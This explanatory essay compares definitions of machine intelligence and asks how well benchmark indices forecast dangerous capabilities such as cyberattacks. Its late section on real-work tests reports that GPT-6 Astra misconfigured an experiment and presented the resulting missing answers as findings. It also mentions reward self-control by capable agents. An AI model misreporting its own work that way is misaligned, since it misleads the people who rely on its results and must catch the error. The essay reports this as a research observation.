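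*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses the narrower question of how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal. It first defines a measure for cases where the goal is known, then extends it to cases where the goal is unknown. Critics have since found examples where the measure gives unintuitive results and others where nobody can compute it. Even a perfect version wouldn't measure intelligence, because a system can be strongly directed toward a goal without being very good at reaching it, like a wasp that repeatedly hits a window.

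### Doing without goals

Some researchers would leave out goals and measure prediction instead. Accurate predictions help with almost any goal, so measuring them might capture general ability without anyone having to choose a goal. Mahoney proposed text compression as a measure of machine intelligence, and it is a convenient test of prediction. The Hutter Prize, for instance, began in 2006 with a challenge to compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia as far as possible.

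Choosing which text to compress reintroduces the question of how to weight tasks. Legg and Hutter point out that a young child knows a great deal about dealing with the world, but hardly any of it would help compress an encyclopedia written for adults. The scoring rule also counts every bit saved equally, so predicting the punctuation of a footnote can improve the score as much as knowing that fire burns.

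Tests of prediction also have trouble with agents that don't want to succeed. Alexander and Hutter note that an agent that deliberately makes wrong predictions does worse than one that guesses blindly. Yet the first agent may need an excellent model of the world to be wrong so reliably. The examiner has still set the goal, which is now to predict accurately.

Empowerment, a more active alternative, measures how much an agent's actions influence what it will observe later, regardless of what it wants to observe. An agent with four possible actions has 2 bits of empowerment if each action reliably leads to a different observation. It has none if all four lead to the same observation, or if the results are random whatever it does. Kapelko (2026) combines empowerment with curiosity, understood as reducing prediction error, in a formal definition of agency. He argues that this combination explains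 why agents would protect themselves and acquire resources without anyone giving them those aims.

The best argument for empowerment is that having more options is useful for most purposes. But counting options ignores their value. A person with a remote control and 1,024 television channels has 10 bits of empowerment, while a doctor choosing between two treatments has 1 bit. Empowerment also depends largely on the agent's situation, so a brilliant person in a locked cell has much less of it than a foolish person with the remote control. A test of intelligence would therefore have to examine how well an agent gains and keeps options, which would mean the tester had made options the goal.

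A commenter on *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* suggests counting the range of goals that an agent can set for itself and reach. This drops the fixed goal more completely than any of the main definitions do. But a paperclip maximizer would never choose to reach a world without paperclips, even if it easily could. The commenter replies that such a goal should count if the agent could learn to reach it when trained to. A tester would then have to impose goals on the agent to find out.

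The post proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. These are intermediate aims, such as gathering energy, that help with nearly any final goal. Machines that make paperclips and machines that make staples would both harness the energy of stars, so they score the same on this measure.

It is much less fair to agents whose goals don't require many resources. The post accepts that an agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would count as unintelligent, however efficiently it did so, and that a very impatient agent that never stopped to gather energy would too. A less extreme case is an agent that wants only to look after one small garden. It would score lower than a mediocre empire builder even if it were the best gardener in the world.

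## Where computing power enters

Two agents can reach the same goal using very different amounts of computation. The Searcher, for instance, uses 1,000 units per task and the Learner uses 10. Some definitions of intelligence ignore this difference. Others divide performance by the computation used, set a limit on computation in advance, or define intelligence as the ability to cope with limited resources.

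### Leaving computation out

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave limits on computation out of Υ. Several earlier definitions mention limited resources, a condition Legg and Hutter call "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, because every agent then faces them. It is wrong if the limits are not fundamental, because someone might discover a vastly more powerful way of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

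They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

Legg and Hutter make a similar objection to W. D. Smith's definition, which admits only problems in the class P, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They think that if a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems as well, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

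The rat example is a good argument against giving extra credit for a small brain, but it doesn't show that testers can ignore resources. Suppose two chess players always draw, one with an hour for each move and the other with a second. Most people would consider the faster player stronger, because she would probably win if she had an hour too. They are estimating how the players would do under equal conditions, which requires knowing the actual conditions. The word "superfluous" is also too strong. The laws of physics limit every agent, but they allow both 10 units and 1,000, so they don't make the Learner and the Searcher comparable.

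Υ does reflect how fast an agent learns from data, because an agent that needs more rounds to understand its environment misses rewards in the meantime. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) calls separating this kind of efficiency from computing time one of the key insights behind AIXI. His example is RSA encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, which is the product of two large prime numbers, but decrypting it requires the primes. A short program can find them by trying every candidate, so AIXI has very little to learn. Running that program would take impractically long, but the task still counts as easy because AIXI has no limit on computation.

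### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up each reply in a huge table. Suppose a judge sends 20 messages, choosing each one from 100 possibilities. There are 100^20, or 10^40, possible sequences, and the table needs a reply for each. If somebody has filled it with good replies, the machine will converse well for all 20 turns without working anything out.

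Nobody could build Block's table. Even if each entry took up only one carbon atom, the table would weigh about 200 billion tons. A table for conversations of 40 turns would need 10^80 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Their formula, Υ, doesn't distinguish the two either. It scores π, the rule that links each history to an action, and a table that lists the same actions is the same rule for as many rounds as it covers.

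A limit on computing steps might not exclude the table either, since finding an entry takes far fewer steps than working out a reply, but a limit on memory would exclude it. A definition that restricts only one resource can therefore still admit a system that uses huge amounts of another.

The table also doesn't show the work that went into writing its replies. Chollet's formula would count the replies as built-in knowledge and score the machine near zero, while Legg and Hutter's would give it full credit for every conversation it could handle. Legg and Hutter's measure is more useful for judging what the machine can do, and Chollet's for judging whether it could learn anything else.

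### Slow environments and slow agents

Computing time enters one version of Υ through the weights of the environments. Legg and Hutter suggest Levin's Kt or the speed prior, a weighting by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, both of which take running time into account. They find this reasonable because people would not usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run.

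Suppose two environments each have a shortest program of 20 bits, but one program takes about a thousand steps (2^10) to run and the other about a trillion (2^40). Υ gives the environments equal weight because they have the same K. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time, so their complexities become 30 and 60, assuming neither environment has a longer but faster program with a lower total. With Kt in place of K, the slow environment gets about a billionth of the fast one's weight.

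Weighting games by Kt doesn't penalize an agent for using a lot of computation. Encrypting a message with RSA is quick, so a code-breaking game can have a low Kt and a high weight, even if winning it takes longer than the age of the universe. An agent with unlimited computing power would collect the full reward.

### Dividing by computation

Goertzel does penalize the agent. His efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which he introduced in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), divides an agent's success by the resources it uses:

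Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, |T|) · (η(Q) / Q) · V(π, μ, g, T)

Q combines computing time, memory and energy into a single amount, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount on a given goal. The sum now runs over every possible Q as well as environments, goals and intervals. The rest of the formula is the same as for pragmatic general intelligence.

With the company's weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for tasks A, B and C, the invented systems get these scores:

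| | Weighted success | Computation per task | Efficient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Learner | 0.52 | 10 | 0.052 |
| Searcher | 0.79 | 1,000 | 0.0008 |

Dividing success by computation reverses the order. The Specialist scores about 500 times as much as the Searcher, even though it fails completely at two of the three tasks. A system that succeeded 1% of the time but used a thousandth of a unit of computation would score 10 and beat them all. Ratios favor narrow systems that use little computation, because success can't rise above 100% while computation can keep falling toward zero.

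The formula also gives higher scores to systems that use computing power unevenly. Suppose two systems always succeed. One uses 1,000 units every time, while the other uses 1 unit half the time and 1,999 units the other half. Both use 1,000 units on average, but the first scores 0.001 and the second about 0.5. This happens because the formula averages 1/Q instead of dividing by the average Q.

Success per unit of computation is still worth knowing. Legg and Hutter say a key goal of AI is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence for the computation they use, though they wouldn't call that ratio intelligence. Similarly, fuel economy matters to anyone paying for fuel, but it ranks a moped above a truck and doesn't measure how much either can carry.

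Goertzel also suggests adding low use of time, memory and energy to the several goals on which he would compare agents. This avoids having to decide how much extra computation a given gain in success justifies, but it leaves the three invented systems unranked, because each more successful system uses more computation.

Chollet mentions computation as a possible addition to his formula. Without it, the formula ranked the Searcher first on task D. If each system used as much computation on D as it did on the other tasks, dividing its score by that amount would give the Learner 0.2, the Specialist 0.05 and the Searcher 0.0027. The Specialist still uses the least computation, but it learned so little that the Learner now comes first.

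### The best program for a given machine

A definition can also hold computing power fixed when comparing agents. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) starts from the classical ideal of perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected value at every moment. No real program can play chess that way. Searching every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, and the program would lose on time. Requiring the best possible use of thinking time for each move doesn't solve the problem, because deciding what to think about also takes time.

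Their alternative, bounded optimality, compares whole programs:

l_opt = the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), among all programs that machine M can run

V is the expected performance of program l when run on machine M, averaged over a set of environments E according to their probabilities. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold a finite number of programs (2 to the power of about 67 million), and a much smaller number of these play legal chess. At least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, which makes it bounded-optimal. A bounded-optimal program therefore certainly exists, while a program that plays perfectly may not.

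Legg and Hutter's environments wait until the agent acts, whereas in Russell and Subramanian's framework time passes while the agent thinks. An agent that is still thinking is effectively doing nothing, so slow programs do badly wherever delay matters, even without a separate penalty for computation. An evaluator could therefore judge agents only by results, as Legg and Hutter do, and still account for speed by including environments that don't wait.

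One of Russell and Subramanian's examples has three routines, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent must answer within 3 seconds, it should use the first routine. With 6 seconds it should use the second, and with 8 the third. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the third routine finishes in time in 30% of cases, so it is worth 0.21 on average. Running the first routine and then the second is worth 0.25 on average, and no other sequence does better.

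A program can do well without knowing its deadline. Russell and Subramanian construct one that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, then 4, then 8, and so on until time is up. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program does at least as well at every deadline as a program designed for that deadline does on the original machine.

Bounded optimality is a standard of good design more than a measure of intelligence. A thermostat's program may be the best one its chip can run, but that doesn't make the thermostat intelligent. To compare systems, a tester needs the value V that each achieves under the same limits. This is difficult when the systems can't share a machine, as with a person and a language model, so the tester has to equalize something else, such as time or cost.

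Hutter's AIXItl is an attempt to put limits on AIXI itself. Its designer chooses a maximum program length, *l*, and a maximum computing time per round, *t*. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before the first round, it goes through every possible proof of a chosen length. It keeps each program of up to *l* bits that it can prove never overstates the reward it expects.
2. In every round, it runs all these programs for up to *t* steps each. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow.
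3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a program could win every round by giving the maximum reward as its estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as the estimate of any program that has such a proof and stays within the limits. But a round can involve 2^l programs. Even with a limit of 100 bits, which is too short for most useful programs, and a microsecond for each program, one round could take about three million times the age of the universe. The search for proofs typically takes even longer.

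Hutter also points out that AIXItl can't use an excellent program if the required proof is too long or doesn't exist. He adds that the program that wins one round may have to continue a plan that a different program started, as if one chess player had to take over another's game.

The limit *t* applies to the programs inside AIXItl, but AIXItl itself may need 2^l times as long, so it is not the best program for a machine that allows only *t* steps per round. Russell and Subramanian have a looser standard, under which a program may need a machine that is faster by a constant factor, but an enormous factor would not satisfy them.

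Goertzel sees a practical algorithm as one that replaces this exhaustive search with shortcuts that work well for the goals and environments the agent faces. AIXI can consider every computable environment because it has unlimited computing power, but a real system has to specialize, using its limited computing power where it is most likely to help.

### Intelligence as coping with too little

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that "insufficient" means the system has too little memory and time for all the information it might store or process. Its developers also can't specify the content of its tasks in advance, and a new task may interrupt the one it is working on. To adapt, the system has to predict the future from past experience and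 divide its limited resources among unlimited demands.

Wang notes that most people don't consider an ordinary program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent, and his definition excludes such programs too. The sorting program also suggests a reply to the claim that resource limits are superfluous. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that every real system has finite hardware, but finite resources can still be sufficient for a particular task. The sorting program's developers gave it a fixed task and enough time to finish.

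The claim that such limits are wrong is harder to answer. A system with enough knowledge and computing power for everything it will ever face no longer seems to fit the definition. Crosby and Shevlin's Resilient Experts were meant to expose this problem. A longer version of the definition calls intelligence a "capacity" to adapt under these limits, and a system can have a capacity that it isn't using. A tester could check by taking away some of the system's resources. But a system that did very well with ample resources and failed badly with few would still count as unintelligent, which seems too harsh. Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, so that the definition better matches how people talk about animals and human experts.

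Wang's definition also doesn't specify how much better a system must adapt to make up for using more resources, so it can't rank the Learner against the Searcher.

In _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, Michael Timothy Bennett builds on Wang's idea and adds a way to compare systems. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some that the other can't. Adaptability includes efficiency with data and energy. Bennett considers a system an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who has to plan useful experiments and work out what causes what. He responds to the view that more computation and data will eventually be enough by commenting that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence".

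Bennett treats the hardware as part of the system. Success depends on the software, the machine that runs it and the environment together, so he thinks claims about the software alone are pointless. The same model on a faster chip is a different system and may be more adaptable.

Bennett's comparison depends on what counts as completing a task. If 60% success is enough, the Searcher completes all three tasks and is more adaptable than the other two. If 70% is required, the Searcher and the Learner each complete only A and B, and neither can be ranked against the Specialist, which completes only C. If each task also limits computation to 100 units, the Searcher may complete none of them. The comparison therefore accounts for resources only if the tasks include a limit on them.

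### One model, many scores

Many language models can now spend more or less computation on the same problem, so a score reported without a computing budget shows performance at only one, unspecified level of computation. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its effort setting with one of two harnesses but hardly at all with the other.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a model with adjustable effort is several agents, because changing the effort changes some of its actions. Υ would therefore give the model a separate score at each setting. An evaluator could use those scores to plot score against computing budget, but would have to record the budget for each point separately, because the formula doesn't include it.

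Russell and Subramanian had already described such a curve, which they call a performance profile. It shows how good a system's answer would be if someone interrupted it at a given moment. Smith went further and defined intelligence as a curve of an agent's total score over time. His agent faces a series of problems and decides after each answer whether to try to improve it or move on.

Suppose that testing the three invented systems at four budgets gives these results, again with the company's weights for the tasks:

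| Budget per task (units) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Learner | 0 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Searcher | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The Specialist leads at 1 unit, the Learner at 10 and 100, and the Searcher at 1,000. Someone who stopped testing at 100 units would have ranked the Searcher last. Russell and Subramanian show that if a system's curve is never below another's, that system does at least as well whatever the deadline. When the curves cross, the better system depends on the budget.

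Reducing each curve to one number requires a weight for every budget. With equal weights, the Specialist averages 0.40, the Learner 0.41 and the Searcher 0.29. If the largest budget gets 70% of the weight and the others get 10% each, the Specialist still averages 0.40, but the Learner rises to 0.50 and the Searcher to 0.59. Choosing these weights raises the same difficulty as weighting environments. The weights are easier to defend when we know how much computation the intended users will have available.

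One can also read the table from a required level of success to the budget needed to reach it. To reach 0.5, the Learner needs no more than 10 units and the Searcher needs between 100 and 1,000. The Specialist doesn't reach it at any budget in the table. This reading is probably more useful to a company that needs a job done to a certain standard.

A system's score may rise with computing power simply because the system gets more attempts. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Counting this as success assumes that someone or something can recognize the right answer. A proof checker can do that for a formal proof, but a doctor who receives a hundred treatment plans may have no way to tell which is best. An evaluator should therefore report the number of attempts and who or what chose the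 final answer.

A capable system might also choose how much computation to use on each problem. In the 1980s paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz recommends that a reasoning system weigh the benefit of further computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. A test can reward this by setting one computation limit for the whole set of problems, because a system that stops early on easy problems will have more computation left for the hard ones. A test that sets the same separate limit for every problem can't reward it.

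Measured resource use also depends on the unit. Running a thousand attempts in parallel may take no longer than running one, though it uses a thousand times the computation. The dollar cost of running the same model falls as chips get cheaper. This is a good reason to list time, computation and money separately, much as Majumdar's resource budget does.

None of these budgets includes the computation used in training. Developers can sometimes replace work at the time of use with work done in advance. Block's table is the extreme case, because it would take little work to use but an enormous amount to fill. Someone deciding whether to buy one more answer can ignore training, since the developer has already paid for it, but anyone measuring how efficiently a system acquired its abilities has to count it. People also prepare in advance, and may answer a question in a minute after spending years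 at school. Giving a person and a model ten minutes each therefore equalizes their time on the task but not their earlier preparation.

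## Which definitions help to forecast dangerous capabilities

Someone who only wants to compare two systems today can choose a definition, set a computing budget and run the test. A government that wants to know whether next year's models could help someone attack a power grid needs more than a ranking. It needs a quantity it can measure now, a trend in that quantity, and a tested link from the quantity to the dangerous ability. These requirements fit into one formula:

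P(D by time t) = Σ P(X = x at time t) · P(D | x)

X is the best score that any system has reached, D is the dangerous ability, and the sum runs over every value X might take. The first factor comes from the trend and the second from the link.

Suppose forecasters expect an index to stand at 180 in a year's time with 30% probability, at 185 with 50% and at 190 with 20%. They also think that systems at those levels have a 10%, 40% and 70% chance of being able to carry out a certain attack. Their forecast for the ability is 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.14, or 37%. If the ability actually appears at index levels about five points lower, so that the chances are 40%, 70% and 90%, the forecast should have been 65%. A mistake about how the index relates to the ability can therefore make a forecast badly wrong even when the predicted trend in the index is right.

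### How the three families do

Υ fails the first requirement because nobody can compute it, and its computable variants haven't yielded a series of language-model scores to extrapolate. It would also give almost no weight to a task with a long description, such as an attack on a particular company's network. Υ is more useful for arguments about ideal agents. For example, Legg and Hutter point out that an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum. This applies to any very capable reward seeker, but it doesn't help predict when somebody will build one.

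Definitions based on a chosen range of tasks do much better on measurement and trends, because testers can give each new model the same tasks. Their weak point is the link between the total score and any one dangerous capability. Suppose a test weights tasks by their share of paid work, and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software) makes up one part in 5,000 of that work. A system that goes from complete failure to complete success at writing exploits would raise its total score by 0.02 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

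The analysis firm SemiAnalysis deliberately avoids economic weights in its benchmark GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's impact is far from evenly spread across the economy. They chose eleven domains where they expect it to matter most, including cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, and left out government and real estate. This gives dangerous fields a much larger share of the 206 tasks than economic weights would. The average score could still rise through gains in finance and law without any gain in biology, so a forecaster would want a separate score for each domain.

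Skill-acquisition efficiency bears on what a system could learn after its developer has finished testing it. A model that can't attack a control system might be able to if someone gives it the manual, and an efficient learner would need less help. But Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for relying on stored knowledge, which can be dangerous without further learning. If task D were making a pathogen, the Specialist would be as dangerous as the Learner and the Searcher, but a forecaster who relied on its score of 0.05 would worry about it least. Scores on the ARC-AGI tests are also a poor basis for extrapolation, because AI systems have gone from failing the newest version to nearly solving it so quickly.

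### Does one number predict the rest?

A tiny weight on dangerous abilities would do little harm if all abilities rose together, because any broad score would then rise with the dangerous ones too. Researchers study whether abilities rise together using factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated scores with a few hidden quantities. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, a single general factor will account for most of the differences between models' scores.

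Most analyses of language models find a general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews the earlier ones. The first, from 2023, covered only 29 models and found three factors, the largest of which accounted for 33% of the variation the tests shared. A later one found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. These percentages aren't strictly comparable. The number of factors also varies, with one team finding eight, and depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop looking for more.

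A large general factor is weaker evidence of a link between abilities than it seems. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 2 to 12 because both increase with age. They are barely correlated among eight-year-olds, and learning new words doesn't make a child taller. Benchmark scores could similarly be correlated because newer models are better at nearly everything.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variation, and scores on it rose strongly with release date. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark score, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The uncertainty in this change is large, ranging from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33, so the data don't establish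 how much of the factor comes from the passage of time.

A factor that rises with time can still be useful to a forecaster as long as developers keep improving all abilities together. It stops being useful when a developer trains a model heavily on one ability or removes one, and dangerous abilities are natural candidates for both.

Zhu also ran a test closer to forecasting. He left out each of four benchmarks of paid work or tool use in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation in the missing scores. A simple average of the eleven explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%, although the advantage of using several factors disappeared with a different kind of statistical model. A single number therefore predicted the scores quite well, but its typical error was still nearly half a standard deviation. The eleven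 predictors also included the other three benchmarks of work or tool use, and none of the twelve benchmarks covered cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Averages also can't predict which individual tasks a model will get right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single number with 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and fields of knowledge such as natural science. A language model rated how much of each one a question demands, mostly from 0 to 5. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale exceeds its ability.

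Researchers rated 16,108 questions, ran 15 models on them, and trained a predictor on each model's results. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The predictor averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's overall average also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability.

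This method has a big advantage for dangerous abilities, because someone can rate the demands of an attack without asking any model to carry it out. But its predictions got worse as the questions became less familiar, especially for reasoning models. Few of the questions were extremely hard or required a model to act over many steps, and a serious attack is likely to involve both. The strongest model that Zhou and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o1, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

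### Two trend lines

The research group Epoch AI maintains the best-known single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach, which places models and benchmarks on one scale even if few models have taken the same tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

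on a benchmark with difficulty D. The slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from published results. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% range.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. On a benchmark of difficulty 170, the formula gives expected scores of 58% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 48% for GPT-6 Astra if the slope is gentle (0.08), or 70% and 45% if it is steep (0.21). On an old benchmark of difficulty 145 with the steep slope, both would score above 99%, too close to show which model is more capable.

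Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Scores also change between calculations. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an earlier score of 166 for Astra. Epoch now also reports its confidence in rankings. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

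The gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra looks much wider on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as a paid professional's, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in 2025, and Fable 5 scored 15.8% in a later round. Anthropic's November figures are 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Astra.

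A small lead on the ECI can mean twice as many finished projects, even if a single kind of ability determines both. A benchmark with a difficulty of 176 and a slope of 0.19 would produce almost exactly these two scores from capabilities of 174 and 169, and that slope is within the range of benchmarks Epoch already uses. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that the ECI misses something important about paid work.

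Epoch's tests on its own work are better evidence that a single number leaves something out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on real tasks from Epoch, including the two in the title, which top the ECI. Those two score about the same on the index, but when people graded their work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. There were few tasks, so the gap between Fable and Astra could partly be luck, but the index predicted almost no gap.

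*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explained in an earlier round why 65% still means a failed task. GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its experiment too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. A manager would have to catch and fix such a mistake, which limits how much labor the system saves.

An attacker may accept a much less reliable system than an employer would. If failed break-ins take few resources and go unnoticed, one success in many attempts is enough, so a system too unreliable to employ can still do harm. Forecasts of misuse therefore need scores for succeeding at least once in many attempts, as well as for succeeding on a single attempt.

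The other well-known trend line is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced for software tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. Extending a logistic curve through those two points would put its horizon for 99% success at about 19 seconds. This is too rough an estimate to take literally, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to near-perfect reliability. Long horizons are also harder to measure, because few tasks take people days and timing people on each one is expensive.

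Hours are easier to picture than index points, and easier to relate to a specific attack. If experts think the attack takes a skilled person two weeks, a forecaster can estimate when the trend will reach two weeks. This assumes that the attack is like the tasks in the test. An attack may require waiting, deceiving people or staying hidden, and the time a person needs for these doesn't reflect how hard they are for a model.

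### From a general score to an attack

The best evidence for testing the link comes from cybersecurity, though much of it compares cyber tests with one another. The ECI alone can't show whether the link holds because its benchmarks include almost no cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch built a separate Cyber ECI by adding 34 cyber benchmarks.

Separate indexes for other fields give a rough idea of how far a single ability can differ from the overall score. Lee found that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. If cyber ability differed from the overall score by no more than four points, a forecast from the general index would be wrong by at most three or four months at the recent rate of progress.

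A specific capability could stray further from the general score. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly on building exploits, it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. We can't check whether the general score had predicted this jump, because the early version of the model has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines more than 10,000 items, from knowledge questions to exercises in which agents attack and defend computers. It finds that knowledge of cybersecurity doesn't imply the ability to attack or defend. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that models with higher general scores did better on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. That supports a link between general ability and dangerous knowledge, but it is weaker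 evidence of a link to dangerous capabilities, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one.

Tests made for a specific domain have problems too. Earlier cyber benchmarks set isolated, staged challenges, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a shift to more realistic operations because static tests no longer capture how leading systems behave. Measuring a dangerous ability directly removes the uncertain link between general intelligence and that ability, but forecasters can still get the trend wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and newer models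 were ahead of even that. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 8 and the second by about 34.

A model can be dangerous without leading any index. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The attacks worked despite this lag because a model only has to defeat the defenses people actually use.

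### How the definition moves the date

In November 2026, Shane Legg, who helped devise Υ and co-founded Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% probability that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028. By this he means, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of mental task that people typically can. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts in April and May about a broader milestone, AI that outdoes 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median forecast was 2050, assuming that the milestone is reached this century.

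The word "every" could account for much of the gap. Suppose someone expects AI to pass the 90th percentile in one occupation after another, at a steady rate from 2026 to 2050. They would give 2038 as the date for most occupations and 2050 for every occupation, based on the same view of AI progress. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses "most" in his standard, which is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it.

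Legg and the panel might disagree even about the same milestone, though, so a 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a cleaner comparison. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the survey's median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. They add that framing the same definition differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

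The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. This conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' explanation of the 69-year difference, which is that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation, and the two medians should be close. A more likely explanation is that people picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". If so, part of the difference between published timelines comes from the wording, even where the milestones are nearly equivalent.

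Better definitions wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions. The survey's forecasts also date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Its median date for AI doing every task had already moved 13 years closer in the one year since the previous survey.

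None of these dates is a forecast of a dangerous capability. A system could write working exploits decades before it outdid the best professionals at every desk job, and it might do ordinary office work well without being able to help anyone make a weapon. A government that waited for AGI under the demanding definition could act far too late, while one that acted when "Minimal AGI" arrived might be early for some threats and late for others.

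### Thresholds by domain, or by generality

AI developers mostly set their safety thresholds by domain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process that begins with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Companies then specify who might cause such an outcome and how. A definition of general intelligence instead starts with a range of abilities, and someone has to work out later which of them could do harm.

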